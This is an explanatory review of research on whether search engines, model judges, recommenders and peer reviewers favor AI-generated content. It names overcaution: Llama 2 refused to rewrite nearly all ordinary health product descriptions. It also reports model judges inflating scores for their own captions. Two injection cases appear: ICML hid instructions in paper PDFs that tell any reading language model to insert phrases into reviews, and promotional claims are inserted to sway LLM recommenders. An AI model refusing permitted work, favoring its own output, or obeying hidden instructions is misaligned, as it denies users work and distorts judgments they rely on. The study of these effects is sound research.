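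The corrected values for these tests are harder to trust because the correction depends on searches of only real clips, and at least some of the published scores for those searches are probably copying errors. InternVideo's scores for these searches are identical before and after shuffling, and in the one-frame test they are identical to ALPRO's.

Training also affected the bias in these tests. Further training on 9,000 real videos moved the corrected value for first place by 49 points toward real clips. When generated clips replaced 20% of the training videos, the value was 90 points lower than after training on real videos alone, and larger shares increased the bias toward generated clips further. In text search, Huang and colleagues found that training on relevance labels can teach a preference for AI text. The real videos may have had the opposite effect because they came from the same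 collection as the real test clips, which would have made those clips more familiar to the model.

Gao and colleagues also trained InternVideo to rank real clips above their generated counterparts. The retrained model still found real clips well, but it never ranked a relevant generated clip first in any of the three test sets. This was true even for clips from CogVideoX, which had produced none of the training examples. A search engine that used this method would go from favoring AI video to almost never ranking it first, even when the AI clip was the better answer.

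### Multimodal judges of image captions

Multimodal models, which process both pictures and text, can also act as judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they favor their own image captions, but did not test AI-generated images. Twelve models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller open models, each wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 pictures. All twelve then scored every caption twice, once with human captions as a reference and once without, giving 1,296,000 scores.

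To separate preference from quality, the researchers averaged each judge's scores for each writer and standardized the averages twice:

standardized score = (score − mean) ÷ standard deviation

They first did this for each judge across all writers, which made strict and generous judges comparable. They then did it for each writer across all judges, so that a writer whom everyone rated highly gained no advantage. After these adjustments, a positive result for a model judging itself means it rated its own captions higher than the judges did on average. Like Żatuchin's equation, the method removes the writer's general appeal and the judge's general leaning, but it also rescales the differences.

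Every model had a positive value both with and without the references. The table gives six of them.

| Judge | With human references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo 7B | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

These values are good evidence of self-preference, but they don't give its size in points on the original scale. With twelve judges, the highest possible value is √11, or about 3.3. A model would reach it if the other eleven gave its captions the same standardized score and its own was even slightly higher. InternVL's 3.02 therefore shows that it stands out clearly from the other judges, but doesn't show that it inflates its scores by a large amount. Disagreement among the other judges can also hide a preference. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen's captions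 so low that it widened the spread, and leaving it out nearly doubled Qwen's value with references, from 0.49 to 0.93.

In one example of favoritism, Gemini gave full marks to its own caption, which mistook wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, that score was 0.24 points above Gemini's average for its own captions, while most judges scored the caption below their usual level. The same misreading of the picture could have caused both the bad caption and the high score.

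Some related models also favored each other. When four models built on Qwen judged one another, nine of the twelve values were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favored two of its successors, which reuse parts of its training process.

A weighted panel of five models reduced the average self-preference value to 0.15. The panel's correlation with human ratings was about the same as that of GPT-4o alone on one set of ratings (0.564 against 0.561) and slightly lower on another (0.590 against 0.615). Koyama and colleagues used human captions only as references and never had the judges score them, so their results can't show whether multimodal judges prefer AI captions to human ones.

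### Art, photographs and advertisements

In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared human-made designs with AI-generated ones. They turned 403 award-winning designs, including 100 posters, into short briefs that gave each design's purpose but left its appearance open. Six image generators each produced a design for every brief. One model judge scored each image separately from 0 to 10 on five criteria, without being told the image's source.

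Of the six generators, only ArtArk had a higher average overall score than the award-winning human works, on both the posters and the other designs. All six scored lower than the human works on originality, which counts for 30% of the total. The judge therefore showed no general preference for generated work, although these human designs were exceptionally good. The project's code is hosted under the name ArtArk-AI, which suggests a link between the benchmark and ArtArk.

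The scores can't show whether people would have agreed with the judge. The award juries chose among the original entries and never compared them with the generated designs, so the awards aren't a human baseline. The images also differ in kind. For each human work, the test used the first image on its award page, which may show only a detail or a film still, while the generators produced a single image for the brief.

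Some evidence suggests that reward models prefer AI-generated images to photographs. These models learn to predict which images people like, and developers use their scores to train image generators. *Position* (2025) tested one of them, HPSv3, on 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or similar effects. Although the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored a clean AI-generated image an average of 5.90 points higher than the photograph that had it. The gap was much smaller when the images with the requested effects were also AI-generated, possibly because they still looked polished. HPSv3 therefore seems to favor polish over what the user asked for, which puts photographers who use these effects on purpose at a disadvantage.

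*PortraitGen* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows a pair in which common reward models scored a generated portrait with distorted hands above a real photograph, but a single example can't show how often this happens. In a larger test with 1,000 pairs of real and generated portraits, two general-purpose Qwen3-VL models picked the one that looked more artificial only 51% and 54% of the time. After special training, the smaller model reached 96%. A judge this poor at recognizing AI portraits can still favor them for their smooth skin or strong colors.

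Other studies have the opposite gap, with human choices but no model judge. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), 800 people chose AI-made advertisements 59.1% of the time. A model that chose them at the same rate on the same ads would show no more preference for AI content than people do. In an earlier part of the study, 400 people saw ads aimed at particular personalities and chose the AI-made ones only 51.1% of the time.

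*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, 2026) analyzed a public online test in which 11,123 people picked a favorite from 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. An AI picture was the favorite of 47% of those with the most negative views of AI art and 60% of those with the most positive views. Picking at random would give 52%. The human baseline therefore depends partly on who takes the test.

People also tended to believe that a person had made their favorite picture, whether or not this was true. They may assume that a person made whatever they like, or they may like a picture more because they think a person made it. If the second explanation is right, hiding the labels doesn't fully prevent authorship from influencing people's choices, because they still guess who made each picture. Researchers could use the same 50 pictures to test whether multimodal models show this pattern too, by asking them to pick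 a favorite and guess who made each picture.

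## Tests of recommender systems

Unlike a search engine, the recommender in a shop or news app can suggest items without a query. It predicts what people will choose next from what they chose before. Their reactions to its suggestions then become part of its training data, and *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes this feedback loop as a major source of bias. Researchers studied the loop before AI text was common. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) reports that the loop strengthens recommenders' bias toward popular items and makes users' tastes more alike.

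### What a recommender can read

The simplest recommenders learn only from clicks, purchases or ratings. If many people chose both item A and item B, the system suggests B to others who chose A. These systems don't process an item's text, so an AI-written description can help the item only by attracting more clicks from people.

Other recommenders also use the items' text, which lets them suggest items that nobody has clicked on yet. News apps need this because articles go out of date quickly. A text encoder turns each item into a list of numbers, and a second network combines the items in a user's history into a list of the same length. The recommender then scores each item as a neural retriever does, with the user's list in place of the query's. Developers train the system to score the item the user chose next higher than items the user did not choose.

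Developers can also ask a language model for recommendations directly. The prompt usually lists the user's past choices only by title, according to *LBR* (2026), so a well-written description may never reach the model. *LBR* also describes a known tendency of these models to recommend items whose names consist of high-probability words, which could favor predictable titles whether a person or a model wrote them.

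### Product descriptions rewritten by AI

In *Source Echo Chamber*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) looked for source bias in text-based recommenders. They used Amazon reviews of health, beauty and sports products, with 11,000 to 18,000 users and 12,000 to 14,000 products in each category. Four recommenders predicted which product a user would review next from the descriptions of up to ten products the user had already reviewed. Each recommender used either BERT or RoBERTa as its text encoder.

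ChatGPT, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote the product descriptions using the same short instruction as in the document search tests. The recommenders, trained only on human descriptions, then ranked lists containing both versions. The table gives the relative difference in ranking quality for the top five places for ChatGPT's rewrites, with BERT as the encoder. A negative value means the recommender favored AI text.

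| Recommender | Health | Beauty | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec | −15.1 | −35.8 | −32.1 |
| SASRec | −37.0 | −29.4 | −40.7 |
| GRU4Rec | −16.8 | −34.8 | −35.6 |
| LRURec | +4.7 | −16.4 | −15.5 |

A value of −40 means the AI version received 60% of the credit for correct predictions. Its shares in the table therefore range from 49% to 60%, a bias about as mild as the one in document search.

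Across both encoders and all four writing models, 85 of 88 values favored AI text. The average was −22 for ChatGPT's rewrites, −29 for Mistral's, −31 for Llama 2's and −39 for Gemini's. Llama 2's average leaves out health products because the model refused to rewrite 97.7% of those descriptions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's rewrites produced the least bias because training had brought the model closer to human behavior, but they did not test this.

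The rewrites sometimes changed the content. In one published example, the human-written description of a deodorant mentions that the maker does no animal testing. Llama 2's rewrite left this out, and Mistral's added that the product is vegan. ChatGPT's version of a skin oil description is much longer than the original and adds praise such as "luxurious". In document search, Huang and colleagues found that making the AI passages longer changed the size of the bias but not its direction, though added selling points could still matter for products.

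To check whether people had a preference too, Zhou et al. asked three colleagues per category to compare 50 pairs of descriptions and say which item they would rather buy. They report that the choices were similar for both versions and that readers did not think rewriting improved quality. This human baseline is small, and the readers were not shoppers.

### AI text in users' histories

When people choose items with AI-written descriptions, those descriptions also enter their histories. Zhou and colleagues simulated this without retraining the recommenders. They replaced a growing share of the descriptions in each history with the AI versions, from none to all, and ranked the same mixed lists again.

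All four recommenders favored AI text more strongly as its share of the history rose. LRURec, which had slightly favored the human descriptions of health products, gradually moved toward the AI ones. The way the recommenders score items should produce this shift, because a history full of AI descriptions gives the user a list of numbers closer to those of other AI descriptions. The same effect should help human text when the history is human-written, yet the recommenders mostly favored AI text even then. Similarity to the history therefore can't explain the original bias, but it can strengthen that bias.

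### One turn of the loop

In the third stage, AI text also enters the training data. SASRec's results for sports products show how one turn works:

1. SASRec trains on human descriptions and the products that users really reviewed.
2. It ranks a mixed list. On a scale of 0 to 100, its ranking quality is 34.9 when only the human versions count as correct and 52.7 when only the AI versions do, so AI text earns 60% of the credit.
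3. A simulated user looks through the list and picks one of the two versions of the right product. The chance of looking at place *k* is (1/*k*)^η, where a larger η means that the user pays more attention to the top of the list.
4. The share of picks that went to AI versions becomes the chance that each item in a user's history appears in its AI version in the next round. At 60%, a full history of ten products would contain about six AI descriptions.
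5. SASRec trains again on the simulated picks and the altered histories, and the next turn begins.

The purchase histories come from real people, but the choice between the human and AI versions in step 3 is entirely simulated. It depends on a version's place in the list, not on its wording.

Suppose the two versions always hold the first two places and the AI version is first in 60% of cases. With η = 1, the user looks at second place half as often as first, so the leading version gets two thirds of the picks. The AI version then receives 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 53% of all picks and loses much of its lead before the next training round. With η = 10, the user looks at second place about a thousandth as often as first, and the AI version still receives almost 60% of the picks.

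Retraining can then increase the lead. The recommender may learn to use AI wording as a shortcut for identifying good matches. Huang and colleagues propose this mechanism for document search, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it in their retraining loop.

### How much depends on the simulated user

The next table shows how strongly the result depends on η. It gives the AI share of the credit, calculated from the published values and averaged over the three product categories. The first column comes from the original test with human histories, and the other columns come from the loop after ten rounds.

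| Recommender | Original test | η = 1 | η = 10 | Only the top place counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec | 57% | 58% | 75% | 77% |
| SASRec | 59% | 56% | 82% | 82% |
| GRU4Rec | 57% | 51% | 79% | 80% |
| LRURec | 52% | 53% | 67% | 78% |

When users also looked further down the list, the bias after ten rounds was about the same as in the original test. GRU4Rec's remaining preference was too small to distinguish from zero. The bias increased greatly only when nearly all attention went to the top place, and Zhou and colleagues used the most extreme setting for their main results. Their conclusion that the loop amplifies source bias therefore holds for users who look at little beyond the top item.

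The comparison with the original test is rough because each round of the loop trained on half of the data. Zhou and colleagues also report that the recommenders showed no source bias for beauty products at the start of these runs, although they had favored AI text for those products in the original test. Some growth with η = 1 is therefore possible, but it would be small.

Real users could also slow the loop by reacting to the text. In the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, people preferred the sellers' own descriptions. If shoppers share that preference even weakly, they would sometimes skip an AI description at the top of the list and choose the human one below it. The simulation cannot show this effect because its click model leaves out authorship. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) gives some support for that omission, since its 1,054 participants could not reliably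 tell news written by six language models from news written by humans. But people can prefer one description to another without knowing who wrote it.

Commercial recommenders also learn from items that people choose through search, browsing or the front page. These choices don't depend entirely on the recommender's earlier output, so they would probably weaken the loop, unless the search engine has the same bias. Finally, every AI item in the simulation is a copy of a human one, and no new products arrive.

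A more realistic simulation could replace the click formula with artificial users that respond to text. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses language models with personas and memories as such users to study how varied recommendations remain over time. In a simulation of source bias, however, the language models may themselves prefer AI text. If so, they would choose more AI items than people do, and the simulation would overstate the growth.

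### A correction and its cost

Zhou and colleagues first ran the loop with earlier corrections for source bias. After ten rounds, the values ranged from −36 to −160, and three of the four recommenders had moved further toward AI text, on average, than without a correction, though some results varied widely between runs. These corrections adjust item scores but not the influence of AI text in the user's history. They also require knowing which texts are AI-written.

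The new method has a language model rewrite every training description, whoever wrote it, and adds a penalty during training:

penalty = |score of the original − score of the rewrite|

The vertical bars denote absolute value, so the penalty is the same whether the recommender favors AI text or human text. The correction for image search described earlier penalized only one direction and could overshoot badly. A second penalty compares an item's score when the user's history contains the original descriptions with its score when the history contains rewrites.

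During the loop, the average distance from zero fell to between 6 and 22, which means the AI share stayed within about two to five points of an even split. The penalty on the items caused most of this drop. Without it, three of the four recommenders again had average values above 120.

The loss of accuracy was small. Ranking quality fell in four of the twelve combinations of recommender and category, by at most 1.65 points on a scale where the uncorrected systems scored 62 to 69. It rose in the other eight, by up to 4.3 points, possibly because the rewrites trained the recommender further to tell similar items apart. Accuracy suffered when Zhou and colleagues made the penalties very strong. An operator would have to pay for a rewrite of every training text. Because the method trains the recommender to score both versions equally, a seller whose description really is clearer would lose any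 advantage from that clarity.

### News articles and reviews

Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, ran a similar test with celebrity news that a fact-checking site had labeled real or fake. They used the articles that 5,000 Twitter users had posted, shared or commented on as those users' histories. GPT-4o mini and the small Llama 3.1 8B generated roughly 56,000 more articles based on the human-written ones.

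When all the articles were written by humans, real news generally ranked above fake news. As AI-written articles entered the candidate lists, users' histories and the training data, real news gradually lost this advantage, and fake news sometimes ranked higher. The changes correlated with perplexity, which fits the idea that familiar wording helps an article rank higher.

The effects of truth and authorship are hard to separate in this result. The models only paraphrased the real articles, because freer rewriting could have made them false. They paraphrased the fake articles too, but also wrote two other versions of each, one with instructions to make it more convincing and one based on the title and a few sentences. AI-written fake news therefore had more chances to improve than AI-written real news. Comparing only the paraphrases of real and fake articles would show more clearly whether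 AI wording alone helps an article.

Recommenders can also learn about products from customer reviews. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) found that recommenders made better predictions when trained on AI reviews than with no text at all, and better still when trained on human reviews. Recommenders trained on human reviews also worked well on AI reviews, while those trained on AI reviews did worse on both kinds. These results measure how useful the text is for predictions, and a recommender trained on human reviews could still rank products with AI descriptions higher. The results also give companies a commercial incentive to keep human reviews in their training data, and the simulated loop leaves out that incentive.

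### Language models that recommend directly

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as curators of social media. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash repeatedly picked ten posts out of 100 from Twitter/X, Bluesky or Reddit. Each prompt contained the text of the posts, without likes or author names, and one of six instructions, such as "Rank these posts" or a request for informative posts. In total, the models received 540,000 posts, counting repeats, and picked 54,000.

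All three models favored polarizing posts. On a polarization scale from 0 to 1, their picks scored about 0.13 higher than the posts they chose from, and the difference was 0.21 with the neutral instruction to rank the posts. They also chose posts with longer words and more posts about news, and passed over posts about daily life.

These results show that models from different companies can share preferences about text even without being told what to look for. But Pagan and colleagues did not record whether a person or a model had written each post. A preference for long words and a formal tone might help AI-written posts, while a preference for polarizing posts might hurt them if they are blander. The study also compares the models' picks with the pool of posts, not with what people would have picked, so it can't show whether models prefer any kind of post more than people do. Rewriting a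 random half of the posts with a language model and asking people to choose from the same lists would address both problems.

Direct recommenders also respond to claims added to a description. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding phrases such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5% across the models tested. A prestigious affiliation reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 32.5%. Either a person or an AI copywriter could insert such phrases, and the effect would not depend on a preference for AI prose.

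*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that ready-made language models often favor popular items less than older recommenders do. This could help AI-made books or songs even if the models have no preference for AI work. Well-known works are mostly human-made and have had years to find an audience, so a recommender that relies less on popularity gives all new works, including AI-made ones, a better chance.

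### AI-written descriptions and AI-made works

In the Amazon test, only the descriptions were AI-written, and the deodorant was the same in both versions. The film experiment by Laurito and colleagues likewise compared two summaries of the same human-made film. Neither test can show whether a system prefers AI-made works.

Recommenders for books, films and music often don't process the work itself. They may receive a title, a blurb, some tags and a record of who liked it. Companies can use AI to write blurbs for human works. *A Language-Driven Framework for Improving Personalized Recommendations* (2025) generates film descriptions when no official ones are available, and cites a system by Acharya and colleagues that described films and books from their titles alone. If such a recommender favors AI text, the bias helps a human-written novel with an AI-written blurb, but not an AI-written novel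 with a human-written blurb.

Researchers could separate a preference for AI-written blurbs from a preference for AI-written novels by giving each human and AI novel two blurbs, one by a human and one by an AI. Changing only the blurb would measure the preference for AI blurbs. Comparing human and AI novels whose blurbs had the same kind of author would measure any advantage of the AI novels, although the novels would also differ in plot and quality. A recommender that never receives the novel's text could favor AI novels only through the facts in the blurb or readers' behavior, for example if readers finish AI novels more often.

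When a system recommends news articles or social media posts, its input is usually the work itself, so a preference for AI wording directly favors AI-made work. Hu and colleagues' test is closest to this case, but its AI articles were based on human ones.

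## What observation of deployed systems shows

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which items competed. On a real platform, AI's share of what people see also depends on how much AI material people upload. Half of a news feed may be AI-written simply because half of all new articles are. A large AI share shows bias only if it exceeds the AI share among items of similar quality that the system could have shown. The figures in this table are invented.

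| Quality | Eligible articles | AI share of eligible articles | Articles shown | AI share shown by an unbiased curator | AI share shown by a biased curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 400 | 10% | 180 | 10% | 15% |
| Weak | 600 | 60% | 20 | 60% | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 40% | 200 | 15% | 21% |

Both curators show much less AI text than the pool contains, because they mostly pick strong articles and few of those are AI-written. The second curator favors AI text at both levels of quality, but comparing only the totals, 40% and 21%, would make it look biased against AI text. If AI articles were better on average, an unbiased curator would show more of them than their share of the pool and could wrongly appear to favor AI text.

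An audit therefore needs to know who wrote each item, which items were eligible and how good they were.

### Peer review at machine-learning conferences

Peer review comes closest to meeting these requirements. Several reviewers score each paper independently, many authors and reviewers use language models, and some conferences publish the papers and reviews on the website OpenReview. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML.

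They detected AI use from word frequencies. The method starts with the frequencies in human-written abstracts, *P*, and in model paraphrases of those abstracts, *Q*. It then treats each new text as a mixture,

(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*

and finds the α that makes the text's actual words most likely. Sharma and colleagues counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if α was above 0.15. In the latest ICLR they studied, that was 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews. The table gives the average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10.

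| Paper | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher ratings than human reviews to papers written with and without AI assistance, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. AI-assisted reviews were also more lenient toward weak papers in general, which can look like favoritism toward AI-assisted papers. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper and used its rating to measure the paper's quality. For papers rated 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews gave about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than the remaining human reviews, while for better papers the gap almost disappeared. AI-assisted papers benefited from this leniency more often because they made up 6.2% of the weakest group and only 2.2% of the papers rated 8 or higher.

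A stricter comparison uses the 10,945 papers that received both kinds of review, so that both reviewers are judging the same work.

| Comparison | Extra kindness to AI-assisted papers | AI-assisted papers in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Different papers in the same research area | 0.376 | – |
| Same paper | 0.096 | – |
| Same paper, rated 3 or lower | 0.038 | 173 |
| Same paper, rated 5 | 0.082 | 66 |
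| Same paper, rated 6 | −0.090 | 65 |
| Same paper, rated 8 or higher | 0.369 | 29 |

Only the first value is statistically significant, though the second comes close (one-sided *p* = 0.058). Sharma and colleagues conclude that the apparent favoritism is spurious, which is a little stronger than their data support. The quality groups contain so few AI-assisted papers that an effect of 0.1 points could easily go undetected, and a regression comparing different papers of middling quality still shows an effect of about 0.5 points. But the same-paper comparison is more trustworthy, and its estimate of 0.096 points is tiny compared with the ratings' standard deviation of about 1.7.

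AI-assisted papers can still benefit from reviewers who don't favor them. If AI-assisted reviews are lenient toward weak papers, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak, that leniency raises the share of accepted papers that are AI-assisted. Sharma and colleagues therefore criticize ICML's decision to match reviewers with papers according to preferences about AI use.

### When the model reviews alone

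A reviewer who uses a model may ignore its output, so Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers without human help. Among ICLR 2025 papers, it scored AI-assisted ones 2.25 points higher than human reviewers had, and human-written ones 1.62 points higher. The 0.63-point difference was significant.

GPT-4o's ratings hardly varied, however, and almost all fell between 6 and 7. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would exceed the human rating by 2.25 points for a paper people rated 4.25, and by 1.62 points for one they rated 4.88. It would appear to favor the weaker group even if it ignored authorship. Among accepted papers, whose human ratings are more alike, GPT-4o's extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers ranged from −0.04 to 0.03 points across the three conferences.

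Other evidence confirms that AI reviews are less informative about quality than human reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared average scores with the final decisions at ICLR 2026. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher human score about 85% of the time and the higher AI score about 71%. Human scores also matched the decisions better among papers with both kinds of review.

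Models do not always rate AI papers higher. On *AiraXiv* (2026), a publishing platform with AI reviewers, AI-generated submissions scored lower than human ones among both accepted and rejected papers. But in the simulation *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers favored papers by models. People who judged 15 of the simulation's pairs of human and AI papers called the human paper superior 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. These pairs had the largest differences in score, so people and models probably disagree less often across all the pairs.

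Area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh a conference's reviews and recommend a decision, seem to discount some of the leniency in AI-assisted reviews. Human reviews agreed with the final decision in 77.7% of cases, and AI-assisted reviews in 73.8%. Up to 49% of the chairs' own written summaries at ICLR 2025 showed substantial AI use. Among papers with equal ratings, those with such a summary had about 24% higher odds of acceptance (*e*^0.214 ≈ 1.24). AI use may not have caused this, since chairs might use AI more often for papers they have already decided to accept. When GPT-4o made the decisions on its own, it accepted 19% of a sample of 230 papers, while the chairs had accepted 47% of the same papers.

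### A randomized trial at ICML

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR 2024 in which papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. The cause is again unclear, since AI may make reviewers more lenient or lenient reviewers may use AI more.

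*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of two reviewing policies at ICML 2026. One policy banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text but not to judge the work. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organizers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. Under the ban, the acceptance rate was 27.0% and the average score was 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 6. Under the permissive policy, the acceptance rate was 26.5% and the average score was 3.32.

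Many reviewers broke the rules. In a later survey, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use it did not allow. For papers moved to the ban, a detector classified 58.8% of reviews as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy, so the ban changed only about one review in five.

This weakens the test. Based on the published spread of scores, the difference of 0.01 points has a margin of error of about 0.04. If the policy affected scores only through these additional AI-assisted reviews, AI assistance could still have raised the score in each of them by roughly 0.2 points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect but can't exclude leniency as mild as ICLR's. The overall averages also don't show whether AI-assisted papers were favored. Comparing the ban's effect on papers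 with a lot of AI text and papers with little would test that directly.

### Errors in detecting AI text

A detector can flag human text or miss AI text. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of human texts and misses a share *m* of AI texts, then

true AI share = (measured AI share − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f* − *m*)

False alarms distort the results most when AI text is rare. If the word-frequency method wrongly flagged only 1% of human-written papers, almost a third of the 3.3% of papers it flagged at ICLR would be human-written. Such errors would make any favoritism toward AI-assisted papers look smaller than it is.

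Pangram, a company that sells a detector, reports much lower error rates. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the company's tool on ICLR 2022 reviews, which were written before ChatGPT existed, and it classified none as fully AI-generated. This is a useful test of how the tool handles purely human text, but not text that a person drafted and a model polished. Kim and colleagues cite a test by Saha and colleagues in which detectors often classified reviews polished this way as AI-written.

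Detectors also disagree about how much AI contributed to a text. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its own method with Pangram's on reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026.

| Detector | AI-generated | AI-refined | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both find AI involvement in more than half of the reviews, but one finds almost five times as many fully AI-generated reviews as the other. Nobody can tell which is more accurate without knowing how the reviewers wrote their reviews.

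Even a single detector's results depend on its settings. The organizers of a track for position papers, which argue for a view, tested Pangram on their own submissions, according to NeurIPS (2026). The tool divides a paper into passages and classifies each one. It flagged every passage in 28.2% of the papers when passages were 250 to 350 words long, and in 2.16% when they were about 100 words. It flagged none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, but shorter passages made it miss more AI text. With 100-word passages, it missed at least one passage in each of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT.

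ICML used a detection method with almost no false alarms. It hid instructions in the PDF of each paper under the ban that told any language model reading the file to include two random phrases in the review. Kim and colleagues report that about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban contained the phrases. The survey responses suggest that the method missed most AI use, a tradeoff for making false accusations so unlikely.

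Emi also found that ICLR submissions with more AI text received lower scores, and contrasted this with experiments in which models prefer their own writing. The two results are compatible because, as in the invented table, AI-written items can be weaker and so do worse overall, even if some judges favor them over human-written items of the same quality.

### Search results and AI answers

The main estimates of how much AI text ranks well come from companies with a commercial interest in search. Graphite, an agency that works on visibility in search and AI answers, estimates that 49.9% of new articles in early 2026 were mainly AI-generated. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the sample was 55,400 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Graphite's separate study, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*,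 found that AI-generated articles made up only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google and 18% of those that answer engines cited.

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) gives error rates for Surfer, the detector that Graphite used. Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT as AI-written and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite generated with GPT-4o. The last column shows the figures after the correction above, assuming the same error rates for all three groups.

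| Articles | Measured AI share | Corrected AI share |
|---|---|---|
| New articles, early 2026 | 49.9% | 48% |
| Articles ranking in Google | 14% | 10% |
| Articles cited by answer engines | 18% | 14% |

The miss rate is probably higher in practice, because publishers use other models and edit the results.

Google ranks older pages as well as new ones, so AI's share of new articles is too high a baseline. With that baseline, a human article would appear about six times as likely to rank as an AI one (86 ÷ 14). If half of the eligible articles predate ChatGPT and half of the others are AI-written, AI's share of the pool is 25% and the advantage of human articles falls to about two to one. Differences in quality could account for the remaining advantage, since many AI articles come from sites that publish in bulk.

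Ahrefs' *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* makes roughly this argument. Ahrefs, which sells search-optimization tools, used its own detector and found that 17.8% of pages in Google's top three positions were at least half AI-written, close to Graphite's figure, and 5.3% were entirely AI-written. Such pages can therefore rank at the top, but supporting the title's claim that Google punishes "bad content" instead would require comparing AI and human pages of equal quality.

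Answer engines use language models to write their answers. If the models also strongly favored AI text when choosing sources, the engines should cite much more of it than Google ranks. In Graphite's figures, the AI share is only four percentage points higher for answer engines than for Google, an odds ratio of about 1.35. The odds ratio for GPT-4's product descriptions was 14. The comparison is loose because an answer engine may get its candidates from a conventional search engine, which has already removed most AI pages.

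Academic auditors have less commercial interest in the result, but they mostly measure features of the sources other than whether AI wrote them. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and examined the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results. Nearly 30% of the websites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results, so Google selects sources for the summaries differently from how it ranks results. The cited sites were more credible on average than the other results on the page. This makes it less likely that many of the citations are low-quality AI pages, but credible sites can also publish AI-written text.

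*User First Intelligence* (2026) collects further audits. One, by Grossman and colleagues, compared the sources that Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini found for 11,500 queries. The sources overlapped little, and the two generative systems favored content owned by Google. Another audit found that the five systems it covered cited Wikipedia most often. In controlled experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI search engines preferred independent coverage of a brand to the brand's own pages and social media. These preferences for certain publishers could easily outweigh a mild preference for AI wording, and they may help or hurt AI text depending on which publishers use it.

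### Music and video

Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The number was around 10,000 a day in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*. Yet AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer says up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically produced by bots to collect royalties. At the 85% rate, genuine plays of AI tracks make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

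This gap can't show how a neutral recommender would treat AI music, because Deezer excludes tracks it detects as AI-generated from its recommendations and editorial playlists. Most listening also goes to songs already in the catalog. A fairer comparison would compare AI tracks with new human tracks by equally unknown artists, using data from before the exclusion began.

Deezer licenses its detector to other companies, so it benefits when people see AI music as a problem that requires detection. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of plays of human-made music, false alarms could account for between a third and nearly all of the measured 1% to 3% share.

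*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who switched to Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, which is indirect evidence about rival services. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users believed they had none. AI music clearly reaches many people without their knowledge, but a large library can easily contain one such track. If one track in 1,000 were AI-made and people picked tracks independently, a library of about 840 tracks would have a 57% chance of including at least one. The figure also doesn't show whether a recommender, a friend or a search led people to the track.

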